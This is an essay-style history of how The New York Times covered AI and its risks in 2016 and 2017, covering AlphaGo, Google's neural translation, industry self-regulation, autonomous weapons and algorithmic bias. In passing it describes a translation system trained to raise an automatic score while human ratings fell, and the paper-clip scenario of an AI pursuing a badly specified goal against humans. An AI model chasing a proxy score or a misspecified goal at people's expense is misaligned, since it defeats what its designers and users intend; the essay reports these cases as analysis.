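# The New York Times and AI risk coverage, 2016 to 2017

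## Who covered AI for the Times, and how had the paper portrayed it?

In 2016 and 2017 The New York Times published news reports, opinion essays and a long magazine article, "The Great A.I. Awakening" (December 2016), about artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it might do. The period opens in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. News reporters describe what happened and quote people who disagree about it, while a magazine writer has room to tell one story at length. Outside contributors to the opinion pages argue for their own views, not the paper's.

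AI became a regular subject in these years. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. They found very few before 2016, then a steady climb to a peak in 2019. A much larger surge came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

### Markoff and Metz

John Markoff was the paper's veteran computing reporter when AlphaGo won. He joined the Times in March 1988 after writing a column on personal computers for The San Jose Mercury News (Computer History Museum, 2016). He worked for the science section from 2010 through 2015 and returned to the business section in 2016 to cover Silicon Valley, according to a TechfestNW biography. He was also on the team that won a 2013 Pulitzer Prize for articles on Apple and other technology companies. He left his full-time post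 on December 1, 2016, but continued to write long-form journalism (Edge, *John Markoff*). He said at his farewell that people would probably remember him for predicting that blogging would be "the CB radio of the 21st century" (Roush, *Tech reporter Markoff retires from NY Times*, 2016).

Markoff had set out his own view of AI in his 2015 book, *Machines of Loving Grace*. It contrasts the computing tradition of artificial intelligence, which takes the human out of the loop, with that of "intelligence augmentation", which builds tools to extend what a person can do. When the book was new, he told Todd Bishop of the technology site GeekWire that designers choose which tradition wins. He rejected the idea that machines were designing themselves, and added that "they're not going to design themselves in our lifetime." He worried more immediately about employment, and expected machines to take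 over telephone jobs, such as sales and technical support, before most others.

In his 2015 essay *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners*, Markoff wrote that there was no evidence that machines were about to think in a human sense. He feared instead that people would hand everyday decisions to algorithms and lose the habit of making them, as drivers who rely on GPS get worse at finding their way. This doesn't prove that his news reports were slanted, but he had ruled out, for his lifetime, a system that improves its own design, and most accounts of a runaway AI depend on one.

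Cade Metz watched the AlphaGo match as a senior staff writer at Wired, having earlier worked for PC Magazine and the British technology site The Register. He joined the Times's San Francisco bureau in 2017, according to Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent*. In an announcement to colleagues, published by Talking Biz News, Times business editor Dean Murphy said that Metz "reads technical papers for fun" and could explain where neural networks fit into machine learning. Metz was already writing a book about the small group of AI researchers who had moved into the largest technology companies.

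Midway through the period, the Times's staff coverage passed from a sceptic about thinking machines to a specialist in the companies building them. This change matters more than it would on a larger beat. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found that a handful of "A.I. alpha journalists" dominated the subject at the publications they studied, and named Metz among the most prolific, with close to 200 articles.

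### The terms and the dangers

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. To teach a network to recognise cats, engineers show it labelled photographs instead of writing a rule for what a cat looks like. After each wrong answer, an algorithm shifts the connection strengths slightly so that the next answer is closer to the right one.

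Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. In networks that process images, early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. Deep learning drove the AI boom of the 2010s.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, as scored by a rule called the reward function. In a board game the rule is easy to write because it can reward wins and not losses. Outside games, the designer has to express a goal in numbers, and the system will pursue a high score even where the numbers don't match that goal.

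Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change accelerates beyond human control or foresight. The two ideas are often discussed together because a superintelligent machine might build a better successor, which might then build an even better one.

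Writers of the time used "the dangers of AI" for at least four things. The first was loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct a powerful system. At its worst, this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI safety research, the technical work of making systems do what their designers intend and avoid harmful behaviour, is partly a response to loss of control. The second was job loss, which can happen even when a machine works properly, because it replaces people by doing their tasks well. The third was weapons, specifically drones and robots that select and attack targets with little or no human decision-making. The fourth was algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people, often inherited from its data or design.

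A reporter in 2016 could test a program for bias by comparing its outputs with public records, as the news organisation ProPublica did that year with software that courts used in criminal sentencing. But loss of control to a superintelligent machine was a forecast, so a newspaper could cover it only by reporting arguments, which made the choice of whom to quote unusually important.

### Thirty years of the Times, paragraph by paragraph

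*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is the fullest measurement of the Times's AI coverage up to this point. Ethan Fast was at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz was an executive at Microsoft, which sold AI.

The researchers collected every Times article from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, read each paragraph. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales, and marked any hopes and fears it contained from a fixed list. The labelling cost $3,825.

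AI coverage fell after 1987, when disappointment with the technology brought on a slump in the field, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout, but specific fears still grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also increased. Hopes for AI in health care and education grew too.

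These results are compatible because Fast and Horvitz counted excitement about a technical breakthrough as optimism, along with the expectation that AI would benefit people. People who fear losing control of AI usually expect fast progress, so a newspaper can become more enthusiastic about what AI can do and print more warnings about it in the same year.

The tripling is the figure most relevant to AI risk, but there is little evidence behind it. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because the numbers were so small, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They checked this rule in only one category, military applications, by reading the paragraphs themselves, and found that about one label in five was wrong (a precision of 0.81). Requiring two votes removed the errors but lost 41 percent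 of the correct labels, and all three workers agreed on only 18 percent of the correct labels. If loss of control had the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be false. Errors spread evenly over the years would not affect the trend. But nobody tested whether workers saw loss of control more readily in recent paragraphs than in old ones, which would distort it.

Fast and Horvitz also looked for the same trend on Reddit. They trained a program on the Times labels to detect fear of losing control of AI, then ran it on comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear rose there too. The program was right about four times in five on a sample of 100 posts, but it was trained on the same one-vote labels, so the Reddit result is only partly an independent check.

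The check was also meant to support a larger claim, that the Times can stand in for public opinion. Ordway (2023), in *Why researchers shouldn't study The New York Times*, objects even to treating the Times as typical of American news media. That objection matters less for a history of the Times itself than the list of fears does. The list includes killer robots, lost jobs, a harmful singularity and cyborg soldiers, but not algorithmic bias, although Fast and Horvitz mention ProPublica's work in their introduction. The closest entry is about machines that lack ethical reasoning.

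In 2008 and 2009, Horvitz co-chaired a panel of computer scientists on the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California, and he and Fast cite a front-page story about the meeting as one event that preceded the rise in coverage.

Their data stop only months after AlphaGo's victory, before the magazine article, Markoff's departure and Metz's arrival.

### What later counts add for 2016 and 2017

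For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched five newspapers from 2009 to September 2018, a period that includes all of 2016 and 2017, and had trained coders read a sample of 399 articles. Well over half of the articles they found, 1,475, came from the Times. (They give the total as 2,485, but their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211.) Their findings are therefore largely about the Times, though they do not report results for it separately.

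Business was the main topic of 41.8 percent of the sampled articles from 2016 and 41.5 percent of those from 2017. Ethics came up in 8.1 percent of articles in 2017, or about ten, and in 26.8 percent in 2018. The newspapers seem to have turned broadly to the ethics of AI just after the period ended. Across all the years, nearly two thirds of articles cited someone from a company, and fewer than a third cited a scientist.

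Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (52.9 percent) than a risk (47.6 percent). Chuan and colleagues also scored how concretely each article described the risk. Misuse, job loss and privacy scored high, while threats to human existence and "runaway train" scenarios, in which machines escape control, scored low.

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, studied coverage of AI and automation in the Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. Work was the most prominent topic over the whole period and peaked in 2016 with 383 articles. They judged media hype about AI to be most visible in 2016 and 2017. Like Fast and Horvitz, they found more optimism than pessimism overall. Their darkest category, "Frankenstein monster", was especially prominent in articles about work. It includes both threats to humankind and algorithms that take people's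 jobs, so it can't be used as a count of existential fears.

Nguyen and Hekman studied coverage in the Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo from 2010 to 2021. Of four data-related risks, the most common was bias, which was not on Fast and Horvitz's list. It came up in 931 of 3,098 articles. Nguyen and Hekman searched for words such as "discrimination" and "racism", so some of those articles may mention the problem only in passing. The tone of the four publications grew more critical over the decade, and the Times had the most negative average.

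By 2021, the Times's coverage of AI was no longer more optimistic than pessimistic, at least on one measure. Vicsek and colleagues read 60 of its articles from the year to June 2022 and found that 43 percent stressed AI's costs and 38 percent its benefits. Superintelligence explained little of this, since only a few of the 208 articles across the study's three newspapers mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five mentioned mass unemployment. The most common complaint was that AI did not work well enough. The rise in loss-of-control fears that Fast and Horvitz measured up to 2016 had not simply continued.

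Earlier coverage is hard to compare with more recent coverage because the categories have changed. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 articles, 100 of them from the Times, into eight themes. These include misinformation, environmental damage and the possibility of a financial bubble, none of which Fast and Horvitz had asked their workers to look for.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares AI coverage with other news from the same regions, which the earlier studies did not do. Using language models to label English-language news from 2022 to 2024, Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI drew cautionary lessons more often than articles from China, India and the Middle East. But about 33 percent of the North American AI articles were negative, against 41 percent of other news there, so the press was gloomy in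 general and somewhat less gloomy about AI. Fast and Horvitz had no such baseline. They found two or three optimistic Times articles about AI for every pessimistic one, which may reflect particular optimism about AI or the way the Times wrote about new technology in general.

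## How did the paper explain AlphaGo and the deep-learning boom?

### Five games in Seoul

The Times covered AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol mainly as a contest between two players, and it told readers more about Lee than about the program. Choe Sang-Hun reported from Seoul. The first version of the story on game one, The New York Times' *Go Master Walloped by Emotionless Challenger, a Google Computer Program* (2016), appeared on March 9. Lee had predicted that he would win the series 5–0 or 4–1. After losing the first game in three and a half hours, he said he had never thought he would lose, and put his chances in the series at 50-50. He knew the game was lost when AlphaGo played a move he had thought impossible.

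In the report, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described how AlphaGo chose its moves. Deep Blue, the I.B.M. computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, tried out enormous numbers of moves, but Go has too many possible sequences for that. AlphaGo narrowed its options using what it had learned from 100,000 games available online and millions more it played against itself.

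This explanation is accurate but lacks detail. Neither the first version nor the fifth mentions neural networks or reinforcement learning, the techniques that linked AlphaGo to the rest of the AI boom. One of AlphaGo's networks suggested plausible moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program had to look ahead only along promising lines. It first learned by imitating human players, then improved through reinforcement learning, with winning as the reward.

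The word "emotionless" in the first headline reflected what people at the match were saying. Hassabis said AlphaGo would never get tired or intimidated. Kim Sung-ryong, a Go master who provided commentary, thought it had made a clear mistake early on without losing its cool. Lee had said beforehand that playing it would be like playing alone, because human opponents read each other's styles and psychology. The word helps to explain why Lee found the match strange, but it doesn't explain why he lost, since Deep Blue had no emotions either.

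Editors later dropped the word "emotionless". By the fifth version, The New York Times' *Master of Go Board Game Is Walloped by Google Computer Program* (2016), they had also moved the scientists up from the bottom of the story and changed "some" who had expected the result to "most". The change to "most" was based on a poll by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. He asked 55 AI scientists the day before the match, and 69 percent expected AlphaGo to win. The sample was small, and the scientists already had a strong hint because AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 in October. Many researchers had previously thought the game was a decade out of reach. Etzioni also found that 60 percent considered the achievement a milestone toward human-level AI.

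AlphaGo also won the next two games. Lee won the fourth when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), and he called the victory "priceless". AlphaGo won the fifth game, making the final score 4–1. Choe (2016), reporting on that game, credited Lee with "a human resilience". Lee said the program's moves had made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right, but he hesitated to say it was more skilled than humans.

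The fourth game deserved more attention as evidence about AI. Lee said he had exploited weaknesses, including a poor response to surprises. DeepMind's program could beat Lee, one of the world's best players, but DeepMind had needed him to find the flaw. A year later Hassabis thought DeepMind had fixed the problem, but he told reporters there could be other gaps "that we don't know either", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* (2017).

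The word "existential" appeared in the Go coverage in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top player in China. But The New York Times' *Google's AlphaGo Defeats Chinese Go Master in Win for A.I* (2017) used it in the phrase "potentially deep existential injury", meaning a wound to human pride.

### Markoff on the singularity

In *When Is the Singularity? Probably Not in Your Lifetime*, published three weeks after the match in Seoul, Markoff (2016) challenged the larger claims people were making about the match. He wanted to correct what he considered a misconception, that computers would outstrip humans within many readers' lifetimes.

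Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had predicted superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030, and the AI researcher Ray Kurzweil had predicted them for 2045. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had warned that such machines might not be friendly. Markoff named all five. He gave four reasons for his doubts but named no researcher who shared them.

He began with the lack of scientific evidence for a singularity. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicts a date, but there can be no direct evidence in advance for an unprecedented event, and the same objection applies to a confident "not in your lifetime". He also attributed the excitement over AlphaGo to "some in Silicon Valley", although his own paper had just reported that most of Etzioni's scientists saw the win as a milestone. The win could be a milestone and still leave a singularity far off, but scientists were excited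 about it too.

He next argued that because scientists don't fully understand the brain, programmers have no good model of intelligence to simulate. This matters only if a machine has to think as people do. AlphaGo's networks are loosely modeled on neurons, but nobody at DeepMind needed a theory of how Lee's brain played Go. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, had made the point in the Times a month earlier, when she asked why nobody is surprised that a car outruns the fastest human.

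His best argument is the history of broken promises. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Pentagon in the early 1960s that human-level machines would take a decade. In 1958 the Times reported that the Navy would have a "thinking machine" in about a year for about $100,000. Yarden Katz, in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), adds a 1977 Times article in which an M.I.T. professor saw "excellent chances" of artificial intelligence by the end of the century. This record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates. But the Navy's machine was a neural network, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and by 2016 neural networks were beating Go champions, so the idea had merit but was decades early. Forecasters could also err in the other direction, as researchers had just done in thinking that Go needed another ten years.

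The last reason was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Markoff thought the singularity depended on it and that it was close to stalling. But AI developers can get more computing power without smaller transistors, by buying more chips or designing chips better suited to AI. That December, Lewis-Kraus (2016) reported in *The Great A.I. Awakening* that Google had been doing both while Markoff was writing. Its new chips did arithmetic less precisely but much faster, which suits neural networks, and one team got 2,000 additional graphics processors within ten days of asking.

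### What "most researchers" thought

Markoff cited no survey for his claim that most AI researchers discounted an "intelligence explosion", or for his stronger claim that the "vast majority" were more sceptical than the public figures he named. Müller and Bostrom (2016) had already surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and those experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

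A larger survey began within a month of his article. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran it in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), contacting 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Only 352, or 21 percent, responded. Respondents had somewhat less experience and fewer citations than nonrespondents, but neither trait predicted their timelines.

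The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45, or by 2061. A reader who was 30 in 2016 will be 75 then, so for younger readers the forecast was closer to even odds than to "probably not in your lifetime." The phrase fits the North American researchers' forecast better, which reached 50 percent after 74 years, compared with 30 years for researchers from Asia.

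These dates were not firm. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when all occupations would be automated, which is logically almost the same question, the estimate was 122 years instead of 45.

Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, 29 percent thought it was probably right, and the rest put it at about even, so the sceptics were at most a narrow majority. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them. Still, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. About 70 percent considered the risk from highly advanced AI, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described it, at least a moderately important problem, and 48 percent wanted society to give safety research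 a higher priority.

Ten years later, some of these forecasts look far too slow. The researchers expected it to take about 43 years for machines to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after some 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). But the survey's milestone also requires a machine to come up with its own theorems, and people had posed this problem.

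AI research is a more direct test, because an intelligence explosion requires machines that can do it. North American respondents thought automating AI research would take more than 120 years. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave a model eight open-ended research tasks and another program to run the experiments. The model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human expert they recruited. The singularity has not arrived, but Markoff's readers had less reason to relax than he suggested.

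### Inside Google Brain

The magazine gave Lewis-Kraus space to explain what the news reports had left out. He began visiting Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, in June 2016. His article appeared on December 14, a month after Google moved much of its translation service to neural networks. He told three stories, each covering a longer period than the last.

The shortest story covers nine months of engineering. In February 2016, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, two leaders of Google Brain, had lunch with Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, and proposed replacing ten years of his team's code. Hughes guessed it would take three years, but Dean promised it by the end of the year. At that point the new system needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence, and the engineers had to make it many times faster before anyone would use it.

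The second story is about how Brain grew from a side project in 2011 into a group that could change the whole company's direction. By then, six companies were competing for researchers and emptying university departments.

The third goes back seven decades, to the first artificial neurons in 1943. Most computer scientists preferred to write rules, and they gave up on neural networks after Rosenblatt's machine disappointed them. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born researcher in Toronto, kept working on networks with many layers. Hinton told Lewis-Kraus that he and his allies used to insist the method would work if they had a really big network, and conceded that this "wasn't a very persuasive argument". Google had the computers and data to test that claim.

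In machine translation, deep learning replaced a phrase-based method that cut a sentence into fragments, looked up each one in a large statistical table, and rearranged the results by rule. That method took little account of how one fragment affected the next. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that works from the whole sentence. One network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. A second network, the decoder, writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, an "attention" component calculates which parts of the source matter most at that point. The decoder then gives a probability to every possible next piece, based on the source and what it has written so far. The system learns from millions of sentences paired with human translations, without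 being given rules of grammar.

### How much better was the translation?

Lewis-Kraus reported that the neural system beat the old one by seven BLEU points in an early English-to-French trial, when a gain of two was outstanding. BLEU measures how far a machine's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text. A program calculates the share of the output's single words that also appear in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, the score is 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼, where B is a penalty for output that is too short. A score of 40 doesn't mean 40 percent of the translation is right, because two good translators will choose different words.

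The published gain was smaller, at about two BLEU points. On a public English–French test, Wu and colleagues reported 38.95 for their system and 37.0 for the best phrase-based one. Combining eight models with extra training raised their score to 41.16. Their paper also reports a gain of 7.5 points, but over an earlier neural system. The magazine's seven points came from an internal trial. That figure may well be correct, since BLEU scores from different test texts aren't comparable, but readers had no published result to check it against.

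Later data better support the other figure in the article. Lewis-Kraus wrote that when people graded sample sentences from zero to six, the new system gained 0.4 on average, about as much as the old one had gained in its lifetime. Wu and colleagues later tested six language directions and found gains of between 0.3 and 0.57, with an average of 0.44. From English to French, the rating rose from 4.93 to 5.30, while human translators scored 5.50. Google also advertised a 60 percent reduction in errors, which meant that the system had closed about 60 percent of the ratings gap between the old software and a human translator.

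The magazine left out one of the paper's results, a small example of training a machine to improve the wrong score. The engineers used reinforcement learning to train some models directly for a measure similar to BLEU. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample may have been too small, that the gain may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what readers value.

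All the ratings were for single, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, 500 for each language direction. The researchers left harder and longer texts for later. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and literary translator, tried some harder and longer texts on Google Translate. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he cited the Times article as one of the accounts that had made him check whether human translators were obsolete.

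He gave the program a sentence about a couple who own "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the translation used *sa voiture* for both cars and lost the contrast. The program translated a German remark that universities had no place for female scholars as "scientists did not question anyway". In its translation of a Chinese memoir, it described a man who supervised graduate students as a graduate student.

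Hofstadter concluded that the program processed words without understanding what they stood for. He also dismissed the bar graphs that showed machine translation close to human quality, since the sentence about the cars had nearly all the right words and still missed the point. This objection is sound against BLEU, which counts words, but weaker against Google's human raters, who were judging meaning. He wrote that nearly every paragraph he tried produced blunders, but he gave no count, and he was testing literary prose. *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a reply on the linguistics blog Language Log, objects that he faulted the program for not translating as well as he does.

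The magazine's opening example had the opposite bias. A Tokyo professor had translated the start of a Hemingway story into Japanese and used Google to translate it back into English, with impressive results. Much later in the article, Lewis-Kraus mentions that the system had trained mostly on sentences of about Hemingway's complexity.

He did include the main caveat. Mike Schuster, who led the engineering, complained to him about a headline that called the translations indistinguishable from human ones. Schuster said the system was much better than before "but not as good as humans", and he hoped it would help people rather than replace them. Hofstadter's examples fit that description, but his forecast was less accurate. He thought even much larger databases would not solve the problem, and he has since changed his mind about deep learning, as the title of a LessWrong post, *Douglas Hofstadter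 changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, records.

Katz, who worked in systems biology at Harvard Medical School, objected to the story of an AI revival and used the magazine article as an example of it. Katz argued that technology companies had taken the statistical analysis of large data sets, hired the academics who did it, and relabelled it "AI". As evidence, Katz showed that "big data" became popular before "artificial intelligence" surged, and that the share of papers mentioning AI at a leading machine-learning conference roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015.

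The label had certainly changed, as Lewis-Kraus admits when he remarks that people stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine has it. But a new label can't explain why people preferred the new translations to the old ones. Katz is more convincing about the impression, which companies encouraged, that machines had already overtaken people in many fields. The magazine article contributed to that impression in its discussion of medicine.

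### Jobs and power, not apocalypse

Near the start, Lewis-Kraus wrote that his story was not about people who expect technology to bring an apocalypse. He later mentioned the fear that an AI built to make paper clips might treat humans like ants, but said neural networks don't work that way. They look for patterns, he argued, so the greatest danger for the moment was biased data.

That is a good answer for a program that labels photographs of cats, but it doesn't cover AlphaGo, which he mentions elsewhere in the article. AlphaGo chose actions to win. The paper-clip scenario is about a system that also chooses actions to reach a goal, but one its designers specified badly.

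He thought professional work was in danger. A machine could "already detect tumors in medical scans better than human radiologists", he wrote, without naming a study. He expected lawyers, economists, financial advisers and eventually programmers to be vulnerable too, along with 3.5 million truck drivers. Grace and colleagues' respondents were more cautious about most work. They gave even odds that machines could drive trucks by 2027, do retail jobs by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. These dates are for when automation becomes feasible, and employers may take much longer to adopt it.

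Radiologists have so far kept their jobs. In May 2025, Steve Lohr reported in the Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that they were in high demand and that the Mayo Clinic employed many more of them than in 2016. Finding tumours is only part of their work, since they also advise other doctors and talk to patients. The prediction about programmers was closer to the truth, because AI now writes much of the code at leading technology companies. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

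The article's most serious warning takes up a single paragraph near the end. Lewis-Kraus wrote that the most important thing happening in Silicon Valley was "the consolidation of power", at a scale and speed that were probably unprecedented. He pointed to Google's 13 data centres on four continents and to the researchers it was training and keeping. He quoted nobody on what Google might do with that power or who might limit it, and almost everyone he interviewed worked at Google.

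## Which dangers did the paper treat as urgent?

Three months before Lewis-Kraus warned about the growing power of technology companies, Markoff reported that five of them were planning to police themselves. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New York Times on September 1, 2016, describes private talks among researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Four people involved, who did not have permission to speak publicly, told Markoff that the group aimed to make AI research benefit people and not hurt them.

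Markoff wrote in his first paragraph that, for the next decade or two, robots taking jobs or "bump[ing] into us on the highway" was a bigger concern than machines turning on their makers, which films had taught people to fear. He cited nobody for this ranking, which matches his own doubts about the singularity. He added that the companies were discussing "more tangible issues", and listed jobs, transportation and warfare.

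The list did not include algorithmic bias. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had focused on it in an opinion essay in the Times that June. She also wanted present harms to come first, but she meant harms that technology companies were causing.

### The companies' plan

Markoff wrote frankly that the companies wanted a "self-policing organization" because they worried that regulators would write rules for their AI work. The companies hadn't settled how the organization would function.

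On the same day, a Stanford University panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report about eight areas of life in a typical North American city. The panel thought it would be misguided to regulate AI "in general", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one field to another. Markoff paraphrased this as the stronger claim that regulating AI would be impossible. The panel's reasoning still allows for rules about self-driving cars or medical software. Peter Stone, a panel member and computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Markoff that the panel was not ruling out regulation.

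The panel left out warfare because it considered military uses outside its expertise, though it might return to them. It also left out the singularity. Stone said that omitting it was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this". Markoff quoted no one who disagreed. The researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed a few months earlier were less dismissive, but their answers did not appear until 2017.

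Markoff told readers about two conflicts of interest. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft funded the Stanford project and took part in the companies' talks, so the report was not an independent endorsement of their plan. Joichi Ito sat on the board of The New York Times and directed the MIT Media Lab, which was discussing a related project with Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn. These disclosures were useful, but Markoff quoted only Stone, Ito and an IBM executive, none of whom objected to self-regulation.

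Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm algorithms do, objected two days later in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. She argued that unnamed insiders at very powerful companies would be deciding what counted as harm, who suffered it and how to measure it, and she wanted "an open, public discussion" instead.

The case for cooperation is that the people who build these systems know most about how they fail, and that a common standard makes it harder for one company to gain by being less careful. Markoff pointed out that technology companies agreed in the 1990s on a standard way to encrypt online purchases. But every online shop needed customers to trust its payments, while a company that sells a scoring program to a court has less reason to care what defendants think of it.

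The companies launched the Partnership on AI on September 28, and DeepMind (2016), one of the founders, promised open discussion and shared best practices. The founding announcement, reproduced in AmCham Norway's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, partly addressed O'Neil's complaint. Members would publish their research under an open licence, give half the board seats to people outside the companies, and not lobby governments. In 2017, Apple and six directors from nonprofits joined the board, according to the Partnership on AI.

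The Partnership on AI could recommend practices, but companies remained free to ignore them. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 because it did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", and because it saw a shrinking role for civil society. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, but the members disagreed too much to support them. The Partnership has survived, with about 140 partners and a tenth anniversary in 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* mostly covers meetings, reports and new members, which is weak evidence that it has changed what companies do.

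That November, Markoff (2016) reported on another new institution, a centre for the ethics of AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The law firm K&L Gates gave $10 million for it, enough at first for two faculty and three graduate student positions. Subra Suresh, the university's president, said the technology was "far ahead of society's ability to restrain it". But he thought others were too optimistic about self-driving cars, and he was right that they would not be in widespread use within three years.

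### Weapons on the front page

Rosenberg and Markoff (2016) reported in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* that the Pentagon had budgeted $18 billion over three years for technologies that included those needed for autonomous weapons. The article ran on the front page on October 26.

They described a test on Cape Cod of a small, unarmed drone available on Amazon. Engineers had added software from a project of Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency. People told the drone where to go and what to look for, and it searched a replica of a Middle Eastern village by itself and found men carrying imitation AK-47s. It had trouble telling a minaret from an armed man, but it correctly classified a crouching photographer with a raised camera as no threat. Soldiers have made fatal mistakes in such situations.

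Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, promised that "there will always be a man in the loop" for life-and-death decisions. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the United States was about a decade away from being able to build a robot that chose for itself whom to kill. He said the country had no intention of building one, but that someone else probably would.

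Peter Singer, who studies the future of war, gave the best reason to doubt Work's promise. After the First World War, the United States helped negotiate a treaty against unrestricted submarine warfare, which means sinking civilian ships without first making sure the people aboard are safe. Six hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American military ordered this kind of warfare. A country that keeps people in charge of its weapons in peacetime may stop doing so when it is losing a war.

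This reporting doesn't fit Markoff's division between tangible problems and science fiction. In February, *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (Markoff, 2016) had covered a former Pentagon official's warning that such weapons could prove uncontrollable because of design failures, hacking or deliberate deception by an enemy. This kind of loss of control doesn't require superintelligence. Markoff added that the prospect of these weapons had already led to an international protest movement and a debate at the United Nations about limiting them.

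### Crawford's case

Crawford's essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* appeared in The New York Times on June 25, 2016. She wrote that warnings about the singularity from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" distracted from discrimination that was already happening.

Much of the discrimination Crawford described came from skewed data. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, Nikon's camera software had classified Asian faces as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's webcams had worked poorly for people with dark skin. A program trained on photographs of mostly white people will be worse at recognising everyone else, even if no engineer intends it. Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. Crawford gave the example in The New York Times of judges who receive a computer's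 estimate of a defendant's risk but cannot examine how it was calculated, because the formula belongs to a company.

She ended by asking who sets priorities. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was an "apex predator". People who already faced bias had more immediate problems. The men's wealth and race have no bearing on whether they are right about superintelligence, but her point about priorities holds even if they are. People whom a faulty system never harms are less likely to notice the fault or pay anyone to study it.

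She and the companies in Markoff's report agreed that current problems should come first, but self-policing in private would have added to the secrecy she was complaining about. (Her own employer was one of the five.)

### What the COMPAS figures mean

Crawford's most serious example was COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts. It scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. The previous month, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) had alleged that the program was biased against Black defendants.

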